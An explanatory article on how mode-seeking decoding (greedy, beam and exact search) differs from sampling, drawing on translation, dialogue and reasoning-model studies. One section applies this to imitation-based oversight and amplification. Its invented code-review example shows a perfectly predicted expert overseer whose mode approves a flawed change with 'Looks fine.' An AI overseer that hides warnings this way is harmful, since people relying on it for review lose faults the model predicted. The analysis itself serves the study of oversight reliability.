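# Mode-seeking decoding as a hazard when predictive models imitate human experts

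## How a prediction of an expert becomes a single answer

Mode-seeking decoding generates text from a language model by searching for the mode, which is the complete output with the highest probability under the model, or for an output nearly as probable. This is a hazard when people use the model in place of a human expert, because the mode can be short, generic or empty, even when the model predicts experts well.

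A language model trained on experts' writing gives a probability to every answer that an expert might write, and a decoding rule turns those probabilities into a single text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on applying pretrained language models, describes two obvious strategies for decoding. Sampling draws an output at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, while search looks for the output with the highest probability. The two strategies can produce quite different kinds of answers from the same model and question.

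### The probability of a whole text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given a question and the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One special token marks the end of the text. The probability of a complete answer is then a product, by the chain rule of probability:

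P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, and yₙ is the end token. The rule is exact, so the next-token probabilities determine the probability of every possible text, and vice versa.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so it shrinks as the text grows. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a text with a probability of about 0.35, and a hundred such tokens give about 0.00003. An empty answer has only one factor, the probability that the text ends at once. Comparing complete texts by probability therefore puts long answers at a disadvantage, however sensible their words are. Paraphrases add to this disadvantage. If an expert could make the same point in fifty ways, the probability of the point is spread over fifty texts, and each may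 have only a little of it.

Training adjusts the model to give the texts in the training data as much probability as possible, and the result is a probability distribution. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, objects to the common description of a language model as a predictor of the "next best word". Choosing a word from the distribution is a separate decision with its own standard of success. Aboulalaâ adds that the training objective has no term for whether a statement is correct. A high probability means that such a text is common in that context.

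### Rules that search for the mode

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast and gives the same text each time, but it does not always find the mode. Suppose an answer begins with "It" with probability 0.6 and with "Yes" with probability 0.4. Twenty equally probable continuations can follow "It", and each completes the answer, so each full answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. After "Yes", the text ends at once with probability 0.9, which gives the one-word answer a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding takes "It" and finishes with an answer one-twelfth as probable as the mode.

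Beam search guards against this by carrying several partial texts forward. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019), a study of neural machine translation, describes the usual algorithm. It starts from an empty text. At each step it extends every unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary, scores each result by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and keeps the n best candidates, where n is the beam width. Finished candidates stay on the list but are not extended, and the search stops when the best candidate on the list is finished. With a width of one, this is greedy decoding. With a width of two, it finds the answer "Yes" in the example above, because the search keeps both first words after the first step. Many systems also divide a text's log probability by its length, or by a power of its length, to offset the advantage of short texts.

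Exact search is guaranteed to find the mode. It cannot try every text, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more texts of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne avoided this by using the fact, which follows from the chain rule, that a text can never be more probable than its own beginning. They first ran beam search and took the log-probability of its answer as a threshold. Then they searched the possible texts depth first and dropped a beginning as soon as its log-probability fell below the threshold, since no continuation could raise it. Whenever the search found a more probable complete text, that text's log-probability became the new threshold. At every point the algorithm tried the end token first, which tends to raise the threshold early and so saves work later. The method is too slow for everyday translation, but it finds the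 exact mode, which the other two rules only approximate.

Greedy decoding and beam search often miss the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne applied all three rules to 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. Greedy decoding missed the mode on 73.6% of them, and beam search with a width of ten missed it on 57.7%. Widening the beam to a hundred lowered the figure only to 53.6%. These misses were useful because the mode was an empty translation for more than half of the sentences. Both methods aim for the mode, but the quality of their output can depend on how far they fall short of it.

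Researchers often call the search for the mode maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that the name is something of a misnomer, because the rule maximises the probability the model assigns to a text, rather than a Bayesian posterior, which represents beliefs updated on evidence.

### Sampling and temperature

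Ancestral sampling draws a token at random with the probability the model gives it, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws the end token. Aboulalaâ compares a single step to throwing a dart at a line of length one. Each token covers a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the next token is the one whose piece the dart hits. The most probable token has the longest piece, so it comes up most often, but not always.

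Sampling each token from the model's distribution, given the tokens before it, produces an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts, because the chain rule makes the probability of a text the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives 60% of its probability to answers that contain a warning, each sampled answer has a 60% chance of containing one, whatever its wording or length. Greedy decoding has no matching guarantee, since picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text.

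Sampling from the full distribution is vulnerable to rare tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is then almost 100%, and the model conditions everything that follows on the mistake. Most systems in use therefore exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen share, such as 90% or 95%, so it keeps more tokens when the model's distribution is flat and fewer when it is peaked.

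Lowering the temperature moves decoding from sampling towards greedy decoding. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Take two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At T = 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at T = 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Above T = 1 the probabilities move closer together, reaching 55% and 45% at T = 2.

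According to Aboulalaâ, developers of conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026, and nucleus sampling with some temperature setting had become the default. But anyone who sets the temperature at or near zero to get repeatable answers is still seeking the mode, one token at a time.

### The typical set

The most probable long sequence usually doesn't look like an ordinary one, though most people expect it to. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times. Heads is more likely on every flip, so the single most probable run is all heads. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 in 10²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

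A run with 60 heads is far more likely to occur than the run of 100 heads because there are so many ways to get 60 heads. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 6 in 10³⁰, and the run of 100 heads is about eleven million times more probable. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ different runs with 60 heads, and their combined probability is about 8%, while there is only one run with 100 heads. Bob Carpenter's 2017 case study for Stan, a programming language for statistics, shows the same effect with 100 trials that each succeed 80% of the time. There, 99.9999% of runs have between 59 and 97 successes, and the most probable run, with 100 successes, is outside that range.

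In information theory, the surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of surprisal over all outcomes. One flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so 100 flips have 97.1 bits. Any particular run with exactly 60 heads also has a surprisal of 97.1 bits. The run of all heads has a surprisal of 73.7 bits, far below the average.

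The typical set collects the runs whose surprisal is close to the entropy. For N independent flips, a run x belongs to it if

| −(1/N) log₂ P(x) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy of one flip and ε is a small margin of one's own choosing. With a margin of 0.1 bits and 100 flips, the set contains every run with 43 to 77 heads, and it holds more than 99.9% of the probability. The run of all heads, at 0.737 bits per flip, misses the set by a wide margin. Meister and colleagues state the general result: for any margin ε, once the runs are long enough, the typical set holds at least 1 − ε of the total probability.

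They also warn that the theorem does not strictly cover language models. It requires a process whose statistics stay the same over time and whose long-run averages settle down. Text does not meet these conditions when each word depends on everything before it and the text eventually ends. But the counting argument still applies. An expert who uses the most common phrase more often than not at each point in a review will still almost never write a review made up entirely of the most common phrases.

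Lowering the temperature changes what a typical output looks like, as well as removing noise. At a temperature of 0.5, the coin lands heads 69% of the time, so a typical run of 100 flips has about 69 heads. At 0.1, a typical run has about 98. At zero, every run is 100 heads, which the original coin would in practice never produce.

*Making the Most of your Model* states the general point as an inequality. The most probable value of a property need not equal the value of that property in the most probable outcome. For the coin, the most probable number of heads is 60, but the most probable outcome has 100 heads. For a text, the property might be its length or the verdict it gives. As Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) stress in *MAP's not dead yet*, a model can therefore give nearly all its probability to good answers and still have a bad answer as its mode. This can happen even when the model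 has no errors.

### Imitated experts in oversight and amplification

Imitation-based oversight uses a model's prediction of what a human expert would say to judge or guide an AI system. Experts are slow and expensive, and a model that predicts them well can comment on far more work than they could. But people who rely on such an overseer read a single text chosen by the decoding rule. That text may mention no fault even when the model gives a high probability to the expert finding one.

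*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) contains a broader proposal of the same kind, which is to have powerful predictive models predict the most useful things that humans might write, such as AI safety research. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as a way to sample from a world in which the prompt is part of the training data, but their demonstrations use temperature zero. Given the heading of a paper that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, produced a continuation in which no single solution exists. When the heading presented the paper as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model produced text with a purported solution. Hubinger and colleagues interpret the first result as a prediction of what such a paper would really contain. That may be right,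 but a single continuation at temperature zero cannot show how probable the others were. In a footnote, they report that they also tried some of the prompts on davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, and that at temperature zero it tended to produce repetition and memorised passages.

Amplification combines many calls to a model to answer questions that one call could not. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a human split a question into subquestions, pass each to a copy of the model, and combine the replies into a final answer. The model then trains on these answers, and the cycle repeats. To reduce the human's work, they train a second model to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the replies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses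 the name imitative amplification for repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has the model's help.

Such a scheme applies a decoding rule many times. The rule picks each subquestion and each reply from a distribution, and the next step receives only the chosen text. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, one pass through the amplified system called each of the two models between three and ten times. Whatever the rule leaves out of a reply is missing from everything built on that reply, and from the data used to train the next version of the model.

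### An invented example: the code reviewer

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a text and a verdict. An expert reviews a change to a computer program, and the change may contain a serious flaw. The expert's attention and choice of words vary from one review to the next. Each review is one of three kinds: a warning that names the flaw, a long approval that explains what the expert checked and why the change is sound, or a short approval that is always the same two words, "Looks fine." A model has learned to predict the expert perfectly, so the probability it assigns to each review is the probability that the expert would write it.

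| Kind of review | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that names the flaw | 30 wordings at 2% each, 60% in total | 25 wordings at 1% each, 25% in total |
| Long approval | 15 wordings at 2% each, 30% in total | 65 wordings at 1% each, 65% in total |
| "Looks fine." | 1 wording at 10% | 1 wording at 10% |

In the first version, the expert names the flaw in six reviews out of ten, but the mode is "Looks fine.", which at 10% is five times as probable as any other single review. The warning's 60% is split among thirty wordings, while the short approval's 10% is all on one wording. All heads was the most probable run of the coin for the same reason. Choosing the most probable review therefore gives an approval, although a warning is the more probable verdict, by 60% to 40%, when the wordings of each verdict are added up.

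The example gives probabilities only for complete reviews. These determine the result of exact search and how often ancestral sampling produces each review. The results of greedy decoding and beam search also depend on how many of the wordings begin with the same words, which the example does not specify.

In the second version, the expert names the flaw in one review out of four and approves in the other three. Approval is now the most probable verdict, at 75%, and the mode is the same two-word approval as before. A person who saw only the mode could not tell whether the expert would have given a warning 60% of the time or 25%. A 25% chance that a competent reviewer would report a serious flaw may well be reason enough to look at the change again, but in this version even counting the verdicts and returning only the most common one would leave the warning out.

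## The case against the most probable output

The argument against mode-seeking decoding is that a model's most probable output is a poor guide to what the model has learned. A model can correctly predict the length, vocabulary and verdicts of an expert's answers even when its most probable output looks like none of them. Most of the evidence comes from tests of translation, dialogue and story-writing models between 2015 and 2020. Tests on recent models are fewer and less direct.

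### The arithmetic of length

Suppose an expert would answer a question in about 20 tokens, and a model gives each token of one good answer a probability of 0.6. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.000037. Suppose also that experts leave the answer blank one time in a thousand, so the model gives the empty answer a probability of 0.001, which makes it about 27 times as probable as the good one.

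The model has made no mistake here. Out of a thousand sampled answers, about 999 would contain text.

At a probability of 0.6 per token, every answer of 14 tokens or more is less probable than the blank, and the gap grows with length. To be more probable than the blank, a 20-token answer needs an average probability of about 0.71 per token, a 100-token answer needs 0.93, and a 500-token answer needs 0.986, but hardly anyone writes 500 tokens that predictably.

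Making blanks rarer helps little. If experts left only one answer in a million blank, a blank would still be more probable than any answer of 28 tokens or more. Cutting the probability of a blank by a factor of a thousand only doubles the length at which it becomes the most probable output. To prevent this at every length, the probability of a blank would have to shrink exponentially as answers grew longer. In a Chinese-English translation model, Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell only moderately as the source sentence got longer, and that the mode was empty more often for long sentences than for short ones.

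### Empty translations and narrow beams

This happened in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation test, where the most probable output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3 and greedy decoding 29.3. Exact search scored 2.1, and its output was 6% as long as the human translations.

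Neither greedy decoding nor beam search with a width of ten produced any empty translations, so the problem had gone unnoticed. An empty translation consists of only the end token, so the search must keep that token at the first step. If more than ten words are more probable than the end token at that step, a beam of ten drops the empty translation before comparing it with finished translations that are less probable. A wide enough beam keeps it while the other candidates lose probability with each token they add, until the empty translation ranks first and the search stops.

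Other models had the same problem. In an older recurrent network, 47.7% of modes were empty, and in a larger, carefully tuned model of the same type as the main one, 25.8% were. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, nearly every mode was empty.

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models were biased towards short translations, and that ruling out the empty translation would not remove this bias. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the new modes were only 30% to 50% as long as the source. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length brought the lengths back to normal. But on the subset of sentences where they tried this, exact search still scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search at 37.0.

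One of their results limits the case against the mode. When they restricted the exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9 on the same subset, better than beam search. In this test, then, the most probable translation was poor mainly because it was too short.

Better search can make the output worse well before the search becomes exact. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) reports an English-French test in which beam search scored 36.4 BLEU with a width of 5, 32.8 with 100, and 14.7 with 500. A developer who tried only widths of 5 and 10 would have seen almost no difference.

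### Why an inexact search worked

Beam search was the standard method for translation even though it often missed the output it was supposed to find. Meister and colleagues therefore looked for a different goal that beam search does reach exactly. They wrote the goal as a score with a penalty:

log P(y | x) − λ · R(y)

Here y is a candidate text, x is the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty R. For greedy decoding, the penalty at each step is the squared difference between the surprisals of the chosen token and the most probable token. With λ at zero, the best-scoring text is the mode. As λ grows without limit, the best-scoring text becomes the one that greedy decoding produces. A similar penalty on sets of candidates gives beam search.

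They connected this penalty with the uniform information density hypothesis from psycholinguistics. According to the hypothesis, when speakers can say the same thing in several ways, they prefer the way that spreads surprisal evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", "that" is optional. Without it, "you" both marks the start of a new clause and begins its content. Including "that" spreads this information over two words.

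The empty answer is as uneven as a text can be, because all its surprisal is in one token. In the example above, that token has about 10 bits, while the 20-token answer has 14.7 bits in total, or 0.74 bits per token, so the empty answer is more probable. But one of the penalties that Meister and colleagues tested sums the squared surprisals, which gives about 99 for the empty answer and 11 for the full one. With that penalty, the full answer scores better when λ is above about 0.05.

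Their experiments supported the idea. Translations with more even surprisal tended to have higher BLEU scores, and adding the penalties raised the score for a beam of 500 from 14.7 to about 36. These results show a correlation and a successful remedy, but they do not prove that evenness made beam search work. If the explanation is right, beam search produced good translations because the procedure has a built-in preference for even surprisal, and high probability alone would not have been enough.

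### Generic replies

Early dialogue systems had a related fault that had little to do with length. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and used a beam of 200 to list its most probable replies to simple questions. The top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know."

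Li and colleagues ranked the replies by average log-probability per token, so length does not explain why "I don't know" ranked first. For the question about age, it scored −0.79, while "Twenty-five.", which is shorter, scored −1.64. They attributed this partly to frequency, since about 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", a high rate for such varied material, while each specific reply was rare.

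Their remedy was to rerank a list of probable replies, also counting how probable the message was given each reply. This favored replies that fit the particular message. "I don't know" can follow almost anything, so it is weak evidence of what the other person said. On a set of Twitter conversations, the number of different word pairs as a share of all words generated rose from 10.7% to 27.0%, and the BLEU score rose from 4.3 to 5.2.

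These models were small by current standards, and nobody would now expect a chatbot to say it doesn't know its name. But "Looks fine" has the same advantage in code review, because it suits almost any change to a program.

### Repetition in longer texts

When a model writes at length, mode-seeking decoding often gets stuck in a loop. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested this with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. With each decoding rule, the model continued the openings of web pages to produce 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

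They also measured perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 12 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
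| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

At these averages, the model gives 200 tokens from beam search about 10¹⁸⁴ times the probability of 200 tokens written by a person. Beam search was therefore not missing human-like text that the model scored even higher.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a model repeated a phrase, it gave a higher probability to repeating it again. This held for nearly every phrase they tried, including random ones. In one of their examples, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university until the passage ended when they used beam search with a width of 32. With a width of 64 or more, it stopped without adding anything to the prompt.

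In this experiment, wider beams reduced repetition largely because they made the text shorter. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) also found less repetition with wider beams in German-English translation where the model saw varying amounts of the source sentence. A low repetition rate is therefore weak evidence that a mode-seeking rule is working well, unless the outputs are also of normal length.

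Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people avoid the most predictable wording on purpose. They cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be informative and so do not state the obvious. If they are right, predicting each word better would not make the most probable text resemble human text. Their experiment did not test this conjecture.

Their data also complicate the explanation based on uniform information density. The surprisal of human text rose and fell from word to word, while beam search produced bad text with low, nearly flat surprisal. Both findings can hold if even surprisal helps only when something else determines the content. A translation has to convey the meaning of its source sentence, so it keeps that content even when its surprisal is even. A story has no such constraint, so a search for predictable words can end up repeating the same text.

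The table also shows a problem with plain (ancestral) sampling. Its samples were considerably harder to predict than human text, which means the model gave too much probability to unlikely words. Ancestral sampling reproduces this model error in the text.

### What samples reproduce and beam search distorts

Many researchers took short and empty modes as a sign that translation models were badly designed or badly trained. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that one cannot judge a distribution by a single output. They argued that one should draw many ancestral samples and compare them with human translations to find out what a model has learned.

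They did this for translation between English and German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. They set aside 6,000 sentence pairs from the training data, translated them by ancestral sampling and by beam search, and compared both sets of output with the human translations. They looked at four properties:

- the length of the translations
- how often each word occurred
- how often each pair of adjacent words occurred
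- how often one word came somewhere before another in the same sentence, which reflects word order

The estimated average length of the samples was reasonably close to that of the human translations, while beam search output was too short in almost every case. For the other properties, estimated agreement with the training data was usually highest for the human translations, followed by the samples, which were sometimes about level with them. Beam search output agreed least for nearly every property and language pair. The same models produced the samples and the beam search output, so the extra distortion in the beam search output came from the decoding rule.

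Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, had already found that beam search overused common words and underused rare ones, while samples matched the training data except for extremely rare words. They also chose ten words and replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two substitutes, in a fixed proportion. Samples from a model trained on this data closely reproduced the proportion, but beam search overused the more common substitute. If an expert uses the rarer of two phrases 30% of the time, a reader of beam search output would underestimate how often the expert uses it.

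Eikema and Aziz then measured how much probability the leading translations hold. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence in their held-out data and in separate test sets. The ranges in the table cover the different language pairs and directions.

| Measure, with 1,000 samples per sentence | Data set aside from training | German test sets | Sinhala and Nepali test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the total probability that the samples covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
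| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples were different | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences for which the beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

For most of the Sinhala and Nepali test sentences, a thousand draws never produced the same translation twice, and they very rarely produced the one beam search had chosen. The empty translation was also rare. Depending on the language pair, it came up at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences. For those sentences, it came up about 1.2 times in 1,000 draws, close to the one-in-a-thousand blank in the arithmetic above. Eikema and Aziz did not run an exact search, but they thought the mode was probably often empty in their models too. They described the mode as essentially arbitrary because it represents so little of the distribution.

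Part of this spread is the model's own error. For French, Ott and colleagues found that two human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from their model scored 28.6. The samples varied much more than the human translations, so the model had spread its probability too widely. An expert's most probable answer may therefore be more probable than these experiments suggest, but its probability would still be small for any long answer that the expert could word in many ways.

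A single sample was also a worse translation than the beam search output. On METEOR, another score for similarity to a human translation, samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets and beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz used samples to examine the model's distribution and did not recommend using a single sample as the translation. To produce translations, they proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, which roughly matched beam search in their tests. Their evidence shows that beam search misrepresents what the model has learned, but not that beam search translations are less useful.

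### Tests on current models

Few researchers have looked for the exact mode of a recent model. The largest models with a published exact search appear to be the seven-billion-parameter models that Yoshida and colleagues tested in 2023. No comparable search seems to exist for a model from 2025 or 2026.

Yoshida and colleagues gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, a Meta model trained only to predict text, and found that its mode, the single most probable output, was empty for 70.7% of them. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions and conversations, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of the instructions. Some of their other modes were also useless. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. LLaMA-7B's modes tended to be good when the question had one short factual answer. Alpaca's and Guanaco's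 empty modes tended to occur on open-ended questions.

Recent publications on decoding mostly repeat the older findings. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as prone to repetition and better suited to translation than to dialogue or stories. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that small beams help but that quality declines beyond a certain width, and it cites work from 2017 and 2019 for the decline.

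In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, using problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Raising the temperature eliminated most of the loops.

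Unlike the explanation based on length, theirs depends on the model learning imperfectly. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's responses, looped 30% of the time, while its teacher looped 4% of the time. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would have looped as rarely as the teacher.

Pipis and colleagues show how greedy decoding can make a student model repeat itself even when its teacher usually makes progress. Suppose the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and repeats an earlier remark 30% of the time. The right step depends on the problem, and the student cannot distinguish it from nine other possible steps. The best prediction it can learn gives each of the ten steps a probability of 7% and the repetition 30%. Greedy decoding then picks the repetition every time, although the ten steps together have a probability of 70%.

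Larger models looped less in these tests, and several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little, so the results do not show that the most capable current systems would loop at temperature zero.

A model's probabilities can also be a poor guide to which line of reasoning is right. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) applied beam search to whole steps of reasoning on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At each step, they sampled several continuations of each partial solution and kept those the model gave the highest average probability per token. Compared with taking a single sample, a beam of four lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for a Llama model and 3.9 for a Mistral model, and hardly changed it for a Qwen model. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps scored the continuations instead, the same search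 raised accuracy for all three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Dalal and colleagues explain the losses as a result of picking the highest of many noisy scores. The more wrong candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by luck. In their simplified analysis, one candidate is correct, Δ is its advantage in true quality, and σ is the size of the noise in the scores. A search is then sure to help only while the number of candidates is at most

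1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This is fewer than three candidates if the advantage equals the noise, and 16 if the advantage is 2.33 times the noise. Their experiment tested the assumption that more probable reasoning is better, which failed for these models. The experiment did not look for the mode of a complete answer.

*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports a milder result from using a log-probability cut-off to separate correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. Raising a very low cut-off made the sorting more accurate, because extremely improbable answers were usually wrong, but a very high cut-off made it less accurate. A strict cut-off may reject correct answers of middling probability, so the result does not show that the most probable answers are bad. It supports using probability to filter out poor answers, but gives no reason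 to maximise probability.

### Telling the mode from the expert

A system that always returns the mode is easy to distinguish from the expert it imitates, even if the model behind it is perfect. In the first version of the code review example, the system writes "Looks fine." every time. If the expert reviewed the same change twice, without remembering the first review, the chance that both reviews would have the same wording is only 2.8%. Anyone who can ask the same question twice can therefore nearly always tell the two apart. No test could distinguish a perfect model's ancestral samples from the expert's reviews, since both would have the same distribution.

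Someone who cannot repeat a question can look at the style instead. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often human writers choose words that a model ranks low. On average across five open models, 25% of the tokens in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles were outside the model's five most probable, so greedy decoding could not have chosen them.

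Garcés Arias and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise machine text by how predictable it was and how varied its wording was. Given one human text and one machine text, the classifiers gave the machine text the higher score about 97% of the time on average. The machine texts came from many decoding rules, including several forms of sampling that exclude improbable tokens, and the results varied considerably with the settings. The figure therefore measures a general difference between human and machine text, only part of which is due to mode-seeking.

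Being recognisable does no harm in itself, and a company may well want a system that is more regular than its staff. It matters for imitation-based oversight because people trust the system for behaving like the expert. Suppose long experience shows that the expert answers a particular question negligently once in a thousand times. Ancestral samples from a perfect model would be negligent at the same rate. A system that returns the mode could be negligent every time, because the negligent answer is the mode if it is always worded the same way and no single good answer has a probability above one in a thousand.

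## The case that bad modes can be repaired

A rare answer can be the mode if its wording never varies. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model can therefore have a degenerate mode without any modelling error. They also argue that the good answers rank just below a few bad ones, so a search that excludes the bad ones can find them.

### A trace of noise

Their argument starts from the training data. Suppose that most training examples are good answers and a small share ε are noise, such as blanks or copies of the question. A question has N equally probable good answers and M equally probable bad ones. A model that learns this mixture perfectly gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad answer a probability of ε/M. The bad answers are the more probable ones when

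ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

With 20 good answers and 10 bad ones, noise must make up more than a third of the data before a bad answer becomes the mode. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, where noise making up about 8 in 10³⁰ of the data is enough.

For a less extreme case, suppose that one example in a million is blank and that the good answers have 40 bits of entropy, as if the writer made 40 independent yes-or-no choices of wording. Each of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) good answers then has a probability of about 10⁻¹². The blank has a probability of 10⁻⁶, which makes it about a million times as probable as any good answer, although sampling would produce it only about once in a million draws. The blank becomes the mode once the good answers have more than about 20 bits of entropy, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

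The formula assumes that all good answers are equally probable, which makes the noise look somewhat stronger than it is. To be the mode, a blank has to be more probable than every good answer, and the most probable good answer can be far more probable than a typical one, as the run of all heads was in the coin example.

Yoshida and colleagues call blanks and copies low-entropy distractors, because they come in very few forms. Noise that comes in many forms has the opposite effect. Suppose every word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model then contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The mode has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any particular misspelling.

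Real data can contain both kinds of noise. *Making the Most of your Model* compares this to predicting the next frame on a television that has static in every picture and goes black for one frame in a thousand. Sampling predicts a picture with static, while searching for the mode predicts a black screen.

### Noise in real training data

Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings, is a common source of training data for translation models. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that about 0.39% of its 1.9 million German-English pairs have German text but no English. At that rate, a blank translation is the mode once a good translation involves more than about eight yes-or-no choices. Developers can easily delete the blanks, but translations that break off early are harder to find. One pair translates a German phrase about EU aid to Iran after an earthquake as just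 "(1)". A model that learns from such pairs may give some probability to stopping immediately, even if it has never seen a blank.

Ott and colleagues had already found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source sentence. They then added copies to clean data. With 1% copies, the BLEU score with a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10%, every beam search they tried lost more than half its score, while greedy decoding lost less. The first word of a copy is improbable, but after about three words the model continues the copy almost with certainty. A wide beam keeps the copy long enough for its probability to overtake that of the real translations. Ott and colleagues reduced most of the damage by filtering the training data and rejecting outputs that shared at least half their words with the source.

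The clearest example of a distractor in a larger model is Alpaca's placeholder for "no output". It occurs in about 0.05% of the training examples (28 of 52,000), but it was the mode, or most probable answer, for 4.6% of the prompts (46 of 1,000).

### What exact search found

Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact modes of five models: a Chinese-to-English translation model, a small GPT-2 model they had trained further to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories, LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Guanaco.

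| Model | Inputs | Empty modes | Typical probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English translation | 2,002 | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Story endings (GPT-2) | 1,571 | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.5 in a million |

Guanaco would give an empty answer in roughly one draw in 400,000, but the empty answer is its mode for one prompt in 13. The story model gives empty outputs the highest probability of the five models, yet its modes are empty only half as often as the translation model's. The story model's endings are single short sentences, so each good ending has more probability. Both results fit the inequality, in which the variety of good answers matters as much as the amount of noise.

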